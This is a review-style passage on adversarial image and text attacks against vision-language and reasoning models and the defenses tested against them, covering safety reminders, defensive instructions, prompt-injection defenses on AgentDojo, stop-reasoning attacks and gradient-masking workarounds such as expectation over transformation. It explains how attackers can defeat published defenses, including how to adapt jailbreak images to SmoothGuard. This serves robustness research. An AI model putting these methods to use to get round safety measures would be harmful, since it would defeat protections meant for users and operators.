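### Why readable text is easier to resist than optimized pixels

An instruction to watch for harmful text can work because the model can still recognize a printed sentence after encoding. FigStep depends on this, since the model has to read the request before it can fulfill it.

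An optimized perturbation doesn't have to contain a sentence that the model could find. The model also can't learn from a general warning about manipulated images what a particular image, such as a photo of a soccer ball, looked like before the attack.

*SafetyReminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested one fixed safety reminder against both kinds of attack. The table shows attack success rates without and with the reminder.

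| Attack | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep (printed text) | 26.6% → 4.6% | 74.9% → 72.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench (harmful content in images) | 13.2% → 1.0% | 58.2% → 50.0% |
| GCG (optimized text suffix) | 79.0% → 29.0% | 94.0% → 51.0% |
| ImgJP (optimized pixels) | 97.4% → 95.4% | 86.6% → 85.2% |

On Qwen2-VL, the reminder stopped most of the printed-text attacks but almost none of the optimized images. GCG and ImgJP both use gradients to make a harmful reply more likely. The reminder cut GCG's success by more than 40 points on both models, but ImgJP's by no more than two. Tang and colleagues don't describe tuning the images to the reminder, so an attacker who knew about it might do better still. The LLaVA column shows that a reminder may do little even against printed text if the model is poor at following it.

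Tang and colleagues' own defense did much better against ImgJP, cutting its success to 4.4% on LLaVA-1.5 and 8.0% on Qwen2-VL without changing the model's weights. Every 16 tokens, a small classifier checks the model's internal state for signs of harm. If it finds them, the software inserts four trained vectors into the unfinished reply to steer it toward a refusal. By then the reply contains harmful text that the model can react to, regardless of how the pixels affected it. The defense would not catch "Cube", because the word is harmless. An attacker with the weights could also include the classifier's score in the loss, which Tang and colleagues do not report trying.

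Hao and colleagues argue that AdaShield fails against optimized images because it adds only text, though they did not test this. They instead optimize a faint image that encodes safety instructions and lay it over every picture the model receives. On LLaVA-1.5, this lowered the success rate of images made with Qi and colleagues' attack from 62.0% to 1.4%. But the overlay is always the same, so an attacker who has it can add it to the picture before computing each gradient, just as with a fixed prompt.

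### One instruction against an informed pixel attack

McDonald and colleagues let the attacker optimize the image with the defensive instruction in place. They printed the sentence "You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore." on a photograph of baseball players. They then ran a white-box PGD attack for 300 steps, with a budget of ε = 16/255, to make the model write the same sentence, so the printed text and the optimized pixels both pushed toward that output.

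Without the instruction, the prompt only asked for a description of the image. The instruction added that the model was a cautious analyst, that text in the image would not influence its answer, and that it should describe only the other parts. In both cases, McDonald and colleagues pre-filled the reply with an opening that correctly described the players. For the attack to succeed, the attacker's sentence had to come next, so a model could comply with the instruction by stopping after the opening.

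The test covered three versions of LLaVA-1.5: the ordinary model, FARE and Delta2. FARE's image encoder was briefly fine-tuned on attacked images at ε = 2/255, while Delta2 was trained on attacked images throughout, at ε = 8/255. The table shows the attacker's loss on the target sentence, averaged over two runs, with the standard deviation in parentheses. Higher numbers are better for the defender.

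| Model | Instruction | Loss near step 100 | Loss near step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | No | 6.4 (1.4) | 2.0 (2.6) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | 2.9 (0.8) | Attack succeeded |
| FARE | No | 7.5 (0.4) | 7.0 (0.5) |
| FARE | Yes | 9.3 (1.1) | 7.2 (0.3) |
| Delta2 | No | 13.5 (0.0) | 12.4 (0.0) |
| Delta2 | Yes | 21.2 (0.0) | 21.1 (0.0) |

On ordinary LLaVA-1.5, the attack reached a lower loss with the instruction than without it. McDonald and colleagues attribute this to the strength of their attack, which could explain why the instruction didn't help but not why the loss fell. Perhaps mentioning the text drew more attention to it. The difference could also be chance, since there were only two runs on a single picture and the losses varied a lot between them.

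On FARE, the instruction appeared to help at step 100, but the difference had almost disappeared by step 300, so a shorter attack would have made the defense look better than it was.

Delta2 is the one clear success, where the instruction raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 and the gap did not close with more steps. But the attack was already failing without the instruction. If the loss is a sum over the tokens of the target sentence, 12.4 means a probability of about four in a million, and 21.1 means less than one in a billion. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the instruction would have stopped an attack that otherwise worked. McDonald and colleagues broke Delta2 in their soccer-ball tests, which used a larger budget and repeated the defensive text up to five times.

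Without the pre-filled opening, the instruction had almost no effect on any of the three models. McDonald and colleagues suggest that the opening makes the model more likely to stop because it has already given a complete description. To test this, they replaced the opening with the same number of random tokens. The instruction then raised Delta2's loss at step 300 only from 11.3 to 12.3, which they count as no benefit. FARE's result fits their explanation less well, because its loss rose from 7.4 to 9.2 with random tokens, a larger gain than with the correct description. In normal use, nobody gives the model the beginning of a correct answer, so the large benefit on Delta2 comes from an unusually favorable setup.

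### Informed attacks on text-only prompts

More evidence about attackers who know the defensive prompt comes from text-only models, on which Nasr and colleagues attacked three prompting defenses. Spotlighting puts markers around trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model doesn't lose track of its task. RPO uses gradients to find a defensive prompt that blocks a set of known jailbreaks.

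AgentDojo is a benchmark in which a software agent encounters malicious instructions in the data it handles. Its fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but a search that adapted its wording to the defense succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Participants in a red-teaming contest found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. One attack beat Prompt Sandwiching by presenting the malicious action as a required step in the user's own task, so reminding the model of that task did not help. Against RPO, an attack that used reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time, and a gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time.

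The gap between 1% and 95% is a reason to be careful with the image results. AdaShield's 2% in *MMJ-Bench*, like the 1%, comes from a test that used attacks prepared in advance. RPO's failure is also relevant because AdaShield's adaptive version, like RPO, refines its prompts on a sample of known attacks. An attacker could also print a message in a picture that presents a malicious action as part of the user's task, though Nasr and colleagues did not try this with images.

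The percentages don't transfer to pixel attacks. Nasr and colleagues' attackers could write almost anything, while a perturbation has to stay within ε, so a prompt may still stop an attack when ε is small, as in the linear example. Their search and human attacks also needed only the model's responses, so a persuasive sentence may be easier to find than an effective perturbation when the model's weights are hidden. The results also don't show how much extra work the prompts caused, because Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computation and tested only whether each defense would hold.

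Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching also address a different problem by helping the model separate the user's instructions from untrusted data. An agent can often ignore a command in an email and still complete its task, but a model asked what shape the ball is needs the image to answer.

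## Defenses that rely on longer reasoning

A defender can also have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Some models do this when a prompt asks for step-by-step work, and others, such as OpenAI's o1 series, learn to do it in training. The defender doesn't need to know what an attack looks like to use this defense. Longer reasoning also tends to improve ordinary answers, whereas AdaShield's warnings made models refuse more legitimate requests.

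### What reasoning adds against text attacks

The best evidence for this defense comes from attacks on text. Zaremba and colleagues ran o1-preview and o1-mini at several levels of reasoning effort, and on most tasks with unambiguous rules, the attacker's success rate fell toward zero as the effort rose. In one attack, the part of the prompt that the model was told to ignore contained 22 solved multiplication problems, each with the answer 42. The real question, 66 × 53, came next. The model's reasoning included the pattern and the possibility of answering 42, but the model then followed the instruction and calculated 3,498.

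Human attackers also had a harder time when the model reasoned longer. Forty red-teamers, who did not know how much reasoning the model was using, needed an average of 11 attempts to break o1-preview's content rules at the lowest effort level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between all took about 16.

Later models show a similar pattern. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine frontier reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most did significantly better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked against all of them.

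Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for resisting an attack: the model must separate the parts of its input, such as instructions and data; rules for the situation must exist; the model must know them; and it must apply them correctly to unfamiliar inputs. They credit extra reasoning only with helping with the last. An optimized image interferes with the first. In the multiplication example, tags mark exactly which text the model should ignore, but no tags separate a perturbation from the photograph, because the attacker may have changed every pixel that shows the ball.

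### Every step depends on the same image

Let r be the reasoning the model writes, q the question and y the answer. The probability of an answer is then

P(y | x + δ, q) = Σᵣ P(r | H, q) · P(y | r, H, q), where H = W · g(x + δ)

The image embeddings H appear in both factors. In a model like LLaVA, the encoder computes H once, before reasoning starts, so H stays the same however long the reasoning gets.

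Reasoning can still help if H contains evidence that a quick answer overlooks. Suppose the attack makes the ball's outline look square to the language model but leaves the seams unchanged. A model that first lists what it sees might mention the seams and conclude that the object is a soccer ball, which is round. If the attack alters the seams too, the model has no evidence in the image to correct its first impression. It could rely on the general knowledge that balls are round, but then it would also be wrong about a toy that really is cube-shaped.

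McDonald and colleagues tested reasoning separately from vision on Attack-Bard, the set of 200 attacked photographs they also used to test Qwen-2.5-VL. They had three versions of LLaVA describe the photographs and gave only the descriptions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose a label with either little reasoning or up to 16,000 tokens of it. Ordinary LLaVA-1.5 described an American coot, a black water bird, as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" at both settings. Delta2, the version trained on attacked images throughout, described a black bird that was possibly a duck, and Claude chose "redshank" with little reasoning and the correct "American coot" with more. Over the whole set, extra reasoning did not improve robustness when the descriptions came from LLaVA-1.5. This test is harder than normal use, because a short description leaves out details that the embeddings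 may still contain.

Asking more questions about the image may not expose the attack either. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) optimized images so that each visual token in Qwen3-VL moved toward the token at the same position in a different picture. At ε = 4/255, the attack fully replaced the original object in 38% of image pairs. In those cases, the model named the attacker's object, confirmed in answer to a separate question that it was present, and denied that the original object was there. When traces of both pictures remained, the model often described them as one plausible scene. For example, when a cat replaced a dog, the model described the cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the dog's picture. The experiment shows that altered embeddings can produce consistent answers to questions the attacker never prepared for, but the answers were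 fairly short, so it doesn't measure what long reasoning would do.

### Attacks aimed at the reasoning

The first systematic test of reasoning against optimized images came from Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*. They ran white-box PGD for up to 200 steps at ε = 16/255 on three families of open models. The questions were multiple choice and came from A-OKVQA, which requires common sense about a scene, and ScienceQA, which draws on school science. They compared three losses:

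- The answer attack raises the loss on the correct choice letter and ignores the rest of the reply.
- The rationale attack does the same, and also pushes the written reasoning away from what the model wrote about the clean image.
- The stop-reasoning attack makes the reply likely to open with "The answer is" and a wrong letter, so that the model skips the reasoning that the prompt asks for.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly under attack. In the "direct" column, the model answered without reasoning and faced the answer attack.

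| Model and questions | Direct | Reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, rationale attack | Reasoning, stop-reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, A-OKVQA | 0.74 | 36.22 | 21.88 | 12.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5, ScienceQA | 1.13 | 56.96 | 49.27 | 22.39 |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B), A-OKVQA | 0.76 | 16.06 | 29.06 | 2.87 |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B), ScienceQA | 1.17 | 31.51 | 44.40 | 11.20 |
| OpenFlamingo, A-OKVQA | 3.52 | 11.14 | 10.79 | 4.95 |
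| OpenFlamingo, ScienceQA | 3.66 | 34.73 | 28.87 | 20.04 |

When the attacker targeted only the choice letter, reasoning raised LLaVA's accuracy on A-OKVQA from almost nothing to 36%. About two thirds of that gain disappeared once the attacker also suppressed the reasoning. Some of the remaining gain may come from attacks that failed to stop the reasoning, which happened on 5.35% of A-OKVQA questions with MiniGPT-4.

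The test makes reasoning look better than it is because Wang and colleagues attacked only questions that the model had answered correctly with reasoning. Accuracy with reasoning before any attack was therefore 100% by construction. Without reasoning, LLaVA got 92% of the same A-OKVQA questions right before any attack, and OpenFlamingo only 35%.

The attacker also used a shortcut that weakens the attack against long replies. Generating a new reply at every step would have been slow, so the attacker computed gradients on a reply that the model had written earlier and refreshed that reply every ten steps. The image changed between refreshes, so the model might have written a different reply to the current image. The attack stopped as soon as the model answered wrongly under this approximation, and it did not resume if the model then wrote new reasoning and answered correctly. Some of the 36%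 is therefore probably due to the approximation. A short reply leaves less room for such errors, which may be one reason the stop-reasoning attack did so well.

The rationale attack was less effective than the plain answer attack on MiniGPT-4. Wang and colleagues examined 100 attacked questions per model and found that successful attacks had usually changed a detail the answer depended on, while failed ones had often changed only incidental wording. If the loss rewards any change to the reasoning, much of the attack's budget can go to words that don't affect the answer.

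The reasoning also tended to follow the altered image. When the answer attack succeeded on LLaVA, the written reasoning changed in 98% of cases, even though the loss did not include the reasoning. In one example from a simpler recognition test, the model explained a panda's markings by calling the picture a black-and-white photograph of a bison.

In that simpler test, the model only had to name what the image showed, as in the soccer ball question. Reasoning raised accuracy under the answer attack from 0% to only 1% to 4%, depending on the number of options. A-OKVQA questions need several facts about a scene, which may give the model more chances to use something the attack left intact.

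Reasoning remained a better defense when the attacker needed one particular wrong answer. For MiniGPT-4 on A-OKVQA, such an attack succeeded 87% of the time without reasoning. With reasoning, the stop-reasoning attack succeeded 63% of the time, barely more than the answer attack's 61%.

### Keeping the model reasoning

Replies that lack reasoning are easy to detect, but Wang and colleagues report that rejecting them raises too many false alarms, because simple images don't require reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a text attack, "Think Less", that makes a model easier to mislead by shortening its reasoning. It worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. They are more hopeful about detection, and point out that a monitor could flag replies with unusually little reasoning.

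A defender who runs the model can also force it to keep reasoning. McDonald and colleagues tested this with budget forcing, which makes the model produce a set number of reasoning tokens before it may answer. This should block the stop-reasoning attack, but the attacker can still use the other two losses. The more effective of those left LLaVA with 22% accuracy on A-OKVQA.

More reasoning also doesn't always help. Zaremba and colleagues compared replies at the same effort setting. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the longest 5% of replies than on replies of median length. The model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker could try to cause deliberately.

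*Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that longer reasoning can also make a model rely less on the image. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that when a model's reasoning begins with a misleading thought, accuracy falls and the final answer contradicts the reasoning more often. Those experiments changed only the text, but an image that corrupts the first step of reasoning might have a similar effect.

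### o1-v on attacked photographs

Zaremba and colleagues also tested o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, on Attack-Bard, a set of photographs that attackers had optimized to fool Google's Bard. The images also fooled GPT-4V 45% of the time. Zaremba and colleagues gave o1-v the possible labels and counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker. McDonald and colleagues put the attack success rate at 46% initially and 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

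The two groups interpret this result differently. Zaremba and colleagues write that more reasoning "consistently improves model robustness" on these images. McDonald and colleagues describe a plateau far above zero, in contrast to the text attacks that reasoning almost eliminated. Both descriptions fit a curve that falls by seven points, or about 14 photographs out of 200. The groups disagree about whether even more reasoning would have kept helping, which can't be determined from this range of effort levels.

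It is also unclear how much of the seven points comes from resisting the attack. The 46% includes photographs that o1-v would have mislabeled anyway, and reasoning that fixes ordinary mistakes lowers the "attack success rate" without undoing any attack. Zaremba and colleagues found that accuracy on the clean versions rose with reasoning too. If it rose by the same seven points, reasoning helped no more against the attack than it did on clean images. The attack was also fairly weak, since nobody had adapted the images to o1-v.

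### Clean and attacked gains compared

McDonald and colleagues measured both gains on other models. They tested five of them in two ways, with the model either answering directly in at most five tokens or first describing the image in detail in up to 500 tokens. The two largest models chose among 1,000 labels and the other three among 30. In each cell, the first number is for direct answers and the second is for answers with reasoning. The gap is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, in percentage points.

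| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) | p-value, attacked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5 → 82.0 | 38.0 → 44.5 | 0.042 | 31.5 → 37.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5 → 68.5 | 27.0 → 27.5 | 0.79 | 36.5 → 41.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 → 67.5 | 13.0 → 18.0 | 0.013 | 44.0 → 49.5 |
| FARE | 61.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 65.5 | 0.0046 | 5.5 → 5.5 |
| Delta2 | 62.0 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 | 0.0045 | 0.0 → −0.5 |

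The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the images where the two ways of answering gave different results to check whether chance could explain the balance between gains and losses. At the threshold McDonald and colleagues set, p < 0.01, only FARE and Delta2, the two models with hardened encoders, benefited from reasoning under attack.

That conclusion depends heavily on the significance threshold. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen would also pass at the more common 0.05. The gain from reasoning on attacked photographs was 13 for LLaVA-1.5 and 19 for FARE, but the test does not compare those two gains. Llama's gain on clean images also fails at 0.01, so the test showed no clear benefit from reasoning for Llama even without an attack.

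The gaps between clean and attacked accuracy are more informative. In all three models with ordinary encoders, reasoning helped more on clean images than on attacked ones, so the gap widened. The attack did little damage to FARE and Delta2 even without reasoning, and reasoning gave them roughly its usual benefit. This fits the idea that reasoning improves answers when the embeddings still describe the picture. It is weaker evidence that reasoning defends against attacks, since Delta2 was as accurate on attacked photographs as on clean ones without reasoning.

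The sixth model, InternVL 3.5 with a 20-billion-parameter language model, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. McDonald and colleagues tested it before and after fine-tuning its image encoder on attacked images, and used budget forcing to set the length of its reasoning. Thousands of tokens of reasoning gave little protection on Attack-Bard before the fine-tuning but raised accuracy significantly after it. In one example, a photograph of a weevil, the fine-tuned model mentioned the insect's snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens and answered correctly. The original model mentioned the snout four times, concluded that it was absent and answered incorrectly.

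This comparison is cleaner than the one between LLaVA-1.5 and FARE or Delta2, because it uses a model trained to reason and controls exactly how much it reasons. McDonald and colleagues averaged 30 runs, which reduces sampling noise but not the uncertainty from using only 200 photographs. Their main example is also one checkpoint from several training runs, and some of the other hardened versions gained less from reasoning, possibly because training had already provided most of the available robustness.

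### Voting and LLaVA-CoT

In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) tested two reasoning methods as baselines for their defense, which rephrases the question and combines the answers. They attacked with white-box PGD at ε = 2/255. ImageNet-D tests object recognition in generated images, and VQA-v2 contains open questions about photographs. The numbers are the share of answers that were correct under attack.

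| Method | ImageNet-D | VQA-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Self-consistency | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer. It works when mistakes are scattered, but an altered image pushes every sample in the same direction. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time. A majority vote over five independent samples is then right 68% of the time. If the attack lowers the model's accuracy to 30%, the vote is right only 16% of the time, so voting makes the attack more effective. The small gains that Xu and colleagues found would have to come from images where the correct answer was still the most likely.

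LLaVA-CoT's gain on ImageNet-D is much larger, at 28 points, but hard to attribute to reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe LLaVA-CoT as a form of prompting, but *From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey, lists it as a separately fine-tuned model that uses beam search, which explores several candidate continuations. If Xu and colleagues ran that model on images optimized for plain LLaVA-1.5, they tested a transfer attack, which would normally be weaker. Their comparison also omits LLaVA-CoT's accuracy on clean images, so the model may just be better at this task.

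Simple changes to the image did about as well. JPEG compression reached 0.51 on ImageNet-D and random image augmentation 0.55, which suggests that these perturbations were fragile enough for many kinds of change to disrupt. Guessing may also explain some of the improvement. In the examples Xu and colleagues show, ImageNet-D questions offer two options, such as jeans or a T-shirt. If every ImageNet-D question did, random guessing would score 0.50, and a defense could raise the score from 0.25 to about 0.5 by disrupting the attack, even if the model recognized nothing. On VQA-v2, LLaVA-CoT gained only six points, while the two image methods reached 0.68 and 0.70.

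Xu and colleagues optimized images against their own defense, including its random rephrasing, and report those results separately. They describe no such adaptive attack on self-consistency or LLaVA-CoT, so the figures for those two methods are best read as upper estimates of how well they would hold up against an informed attacker.

### Tests on newer models

Recent models reason far more than those of 2024, but they remain vulnerable to altered images. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a transfer attack that succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, up from 40% and 85% with an earlier attack. These figures don't compare different amounts of reasoning, so longer reasoning might still have lowered the success rates.

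Reasoning may make models easier to jailbreak. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) cites several recent studies in which stronger reasoning had this effect. It proposes steering the model back toward safe behavior in the first few steps of reasoning, which keeps the reasoning but no longer relies on its length alone.

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which writes its reasoning in words, with three models built on it that reason in a small number of internal vectors instead. The table shows accuracy on three sets of visual questions before and after a white-box attack at ε = 4/255.

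| Model | V* | MMVP | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (written reasoning) | 42.0% → 8.7% | 72.7% → 10.9% | 56.0% → 18.3% |
| LVR (internal vectors) | 72.0% → 0.3% | 70.7% → 3.3% | 62.0% → 11.3% |
| Monet (internal vectors) | 70.0% → 3.3% | 68.7% → 3.8% | 59.0% → 8.7% |
| SkiLa (internal vectors) | 73.0% → 6.3% | 68.7% → 1.8% | 55.0% → 5.0% |

Chen and colleagues raised the probability of a wrong answer at the punctuation mark that ends the question, before any reasoning begins, and repeated the update until the model's answer was wrong. This meant the attacker did not need to predict the reasoning, which Zaremba and colleagues had tried to do with soft tokens. Some of the damage did not come from optimization, since random changes within the same budget lowered Qwen's accuracy to between 29% and 54%.

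Qwen kept more of its accuracy than the other three models, but this is weak evidence that written reasoning offers protection, because the other models were making little use of their reasoning. When Chen and colleagues replaced those models' internal vectors with zeros, accuracy hardly changed. A fairer comparison would be to attack Qwen with and without its written reasoning, optimizing the image separately for each.

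## How randomness hides the gradient

A gradient attack can fail even when a model is easy to fool. Adversarial images may exist within the perturbation budget although the gradient does not point toward them, which is called gradient masking. Defenses that randomly rephrase the question or sample several answers are prone to it because the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it. An attacker who uses only one gradient sample per step may therefore make little progress.

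The problem is older than vision-language models. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers on defending image classifiers, all accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper reported resistance to white-box attacks. Seven of the defenses relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, which is gradient masking that results from how a defense is built. The team broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, while staying within the limits the original papers had set on the attacker.

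### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Athalye and colleagues describe three forms:

- A shattered gradient is missing or wrong. The usual cause is a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, though numerical errors can have the same effect.
- A stochastic gradient changes from run to run because the defense alters the image or the network at random.
- A vanishing or exploding gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control on its way back through a very long computation. Defenses that clean an image by running a network over it many times often have this problem.

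Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the encoder processes the image. Values of 118 and 120 both become 128, so the gradient at 118 is zero and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. At ε = 8/255, though, the attacker can lower that pixel to 111, which rounds to 96. The attacker can still change what the model receives, but can't tell from the gradient which pixels to push across a threshold.

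The remedy is to keep the real rounding when running the model and use a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. If g is the rounding step and f the rest of the model, g(x) is close to x, so the attacker can treat the slope of g as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

In the example, the attacker runs the model on 128, calculates how changing that value would affect the loss, and adjusts the original 118 accordingly. After a few updates in the same direction, the value crosses the threshold. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. In general, it can use any smooth function that resembles the broken step. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more updates.

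With this stand-in, Athalye and colleagues defeated JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of color levels. A related defense rebuilds the image from patches of clean pictures, a process that is both random and impossible to differentiate. They beat it by combining a stand-in with averaging. The best defenses in the original defense paper had kept accuracy above 60% under that paper's strongest attack, but accuracy fell to 0% in the new tests.

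A false reading can also mislead the defender. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, like the level in a thermometer, and its designers combined it with training on attacked images. They reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, while the same kind of training without the encoding keeps roughly 50%. The encoding had weakened the attack that generated the training images, so the model never learned to handle a strong one. In the original results, images optimized on a different model had lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the direct white-box attack had. This was a warning sign, because the white-box attacker had more information.

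When gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can sometimes avoid the long computation. If a defense cleans images by moving them toward a set of typical pictures, the attacker can search only among pictures that the cleaning step would leave alone. The attacker writes x = h(z), where h produces such pictures, and optimizes z. Using a stand-in for the cleaning step may also work. This lowered the accuracy of PixelDefend, which adjusts an image to make it more probable under an image generator, from a reported 46% on CIFAR-10 to 9%. The one partial success was against Defense-GAN, a similar cleaner, where the attack worked 45% of the time.

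### Averaging over the randomness

For a random defense, the attacker wants the direction that works on average. Let t be one random change that the defense might make, such as a resizing of the image, and let T be the distribution it comes from. Expectation over transformation, or EoT, uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x)), with t₁ … tₖ drawn from T

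The attacker draws k random changes, computes a gradient for each, averages the gradients and uses the result to update the pixels. The attacker must know how the defense makes its random choices, but not which choices it will make for a particular image. If the defense rephrases the question, t changes the text and the rest of the formula stays the same.

Averaging more draws makes the sign of the estimated gradient more reliable. Suppose one pixel value has a true average gradient of 0.1, and each reading adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of k readings has noise with a standard deviation of 1/√k, so its sign is correct with probability p = Φ(0.1 · √k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. PGD uses only the sign. If all pixel values behave like this one, a single step of full size ε in the linear model gains, on average, 2p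 − 1 times what it would with a noiseless gradient.

| Readings averaged | Sign correct | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 | 62% | 25% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
| 400 | 98% | 95% |

In the soccer-ball calculation, a budget of 8/255 gained 10.6 logits. With one noisy reading, a step of the same size gains about 0.8 logits, too little to overcome the 4-logit lead of "round". With 100 readings, it gains about 7.2, and the answer changes to "cube". The randomness does not remove the adversarial image, and the model would still give the wrong answer if someone found it.

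Taking many small steps partly substitutes for averaging, because each step uses a new gradient reading. If the steps are too large, the noise still dominates. With ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 2/255, a few unlucky readings are enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other, and its average change in the long run is only about a quarter of the full useful change. With steps a tenth as large, the average rises to about 86%, but reaching it takes several hundred steps. A test with 10 or 20 steps of ordinary size and one reading per step would make almost any sufficiently noisy defense look effective.

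Athalye and colleagues broke a defense that resized each image at random and placed it at a random position on a blank background. Its designers had tested it with images optimized against a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and dismissed a larger set as "computationally impossible". Accuracy under that attack was 32.8%, because the images were fitted too closely to the fixed set. Athalye and colleagues drew new sizes and positions at every step instead. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Another defense switched off parts of the network at random, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy to 0%.

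The other two papers trained classifiers on attacked images, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness either had reported. In one of them, Mądry and colleagues' classifier kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

### Random noise on images for language models

Randomness can provide real protection. In randomized smoothing, the defender trains a classifier on noisy images, classifies perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of each new image and takes a vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, a theorem guarantees, with high probability, that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result. The guarantee is based on the votes, so it does not depend on any attack having failed.

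*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang et al., 2025) applies a similar procedure to vision-language models, but without such a guarantee. It makes nine noisy copies of the image, and the model answers once for each copy and once for the original. SmoothGuard then converts the ten answers to vectors, sorts them into two clusters and returns the most typical answer from the larger cluster. On LLaVA-1.5, this lowered the average success rate of a jailbreak image from 41.4% to 23.5% across seven categories of harmful request.

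The attack used a single image, prepared in advance and reused for every request. Su and colleagues do not report optimizing an image with the noise included, which would take only a few extra lines of code. The attacker would add fresh noise before computing each gradient and average several gradients. They could ignore the clustering, because an image that works on most noisy copies also controls the larger cluster. The drop from 41.4% to 23.5% is therefore good evidence that the defense helps against people who reuse old images, but weak evidence that it helps against an informed attacker.

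This way of testing is common. *Beyond False Stability* (2026), which proposes a rule for when to apply such defenses to CLIP, optimizes its images on CLIP with no defense in place and describes this as the standard setting. The setting is realistic because an attacker may have the public model without knowing what the operator has added to it, but a defense tested only in this way may stop working once its design becomes known.

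### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced an image-classification defense that combined randomness and voting in a way that seemed to avoid these earlier failures. The defense needs no training on attacked images and runs the network only once per image, so it takes much less compute than randomized smoothing.

The defense first makes several copies of the image at different resolutions. It shrinks each copy, adds noise, enlarges it again and adds more noise, along with small random shifts in position, contrast and color. The network processes the stack of copies together. The defense then collects predictions from several layers, whereas an ordinary classifier would use only the last one. This is meant to force a perturbation to survive at every resolution and mislead many layers at once.

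A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so the layer's top-scoring class gets 0. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores, so the highest score for every class is 0. Each class's final score is its third-highest score among the layers.

For example, say that four of five layers prefer "cat" to "dog" by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and an attack makes the fifth prefer "dog" by 20. With a simple average, "dog" wins by 2 points. Under CrossMax, the third-highest value is 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so "cat" wins and the extreme layer has no influence. This also hinders gradient attacks, because the 2-point lead of "cat" depends only on the layer whose margin is 2, and the gradient through the other four layers is zero. Even if changing those layers would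 help the attacker, the attacker can't tell from the gradient until their order changes.

Two results gave good reason to take the defense seriously. Its accuracy held up against AutoAttack, a widely used package of automated attacks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also optimized a blank image toward a class such as "cat", with no limit on the changes, and the result had recognizable cat-like features. Truly robust models often behave this way, so the gradients seemed meaningful.

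In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first plotted the loss around an image. One axis pointed toward a known adversarial image, and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The surface was covered in tall spikes, with many small dips where gradient descent could get stuck. When they used the same random choices in every run, the surface became smooth but still had a large dip. When they averaged over many random draws, the overall slope became visible and only small spikes remained.

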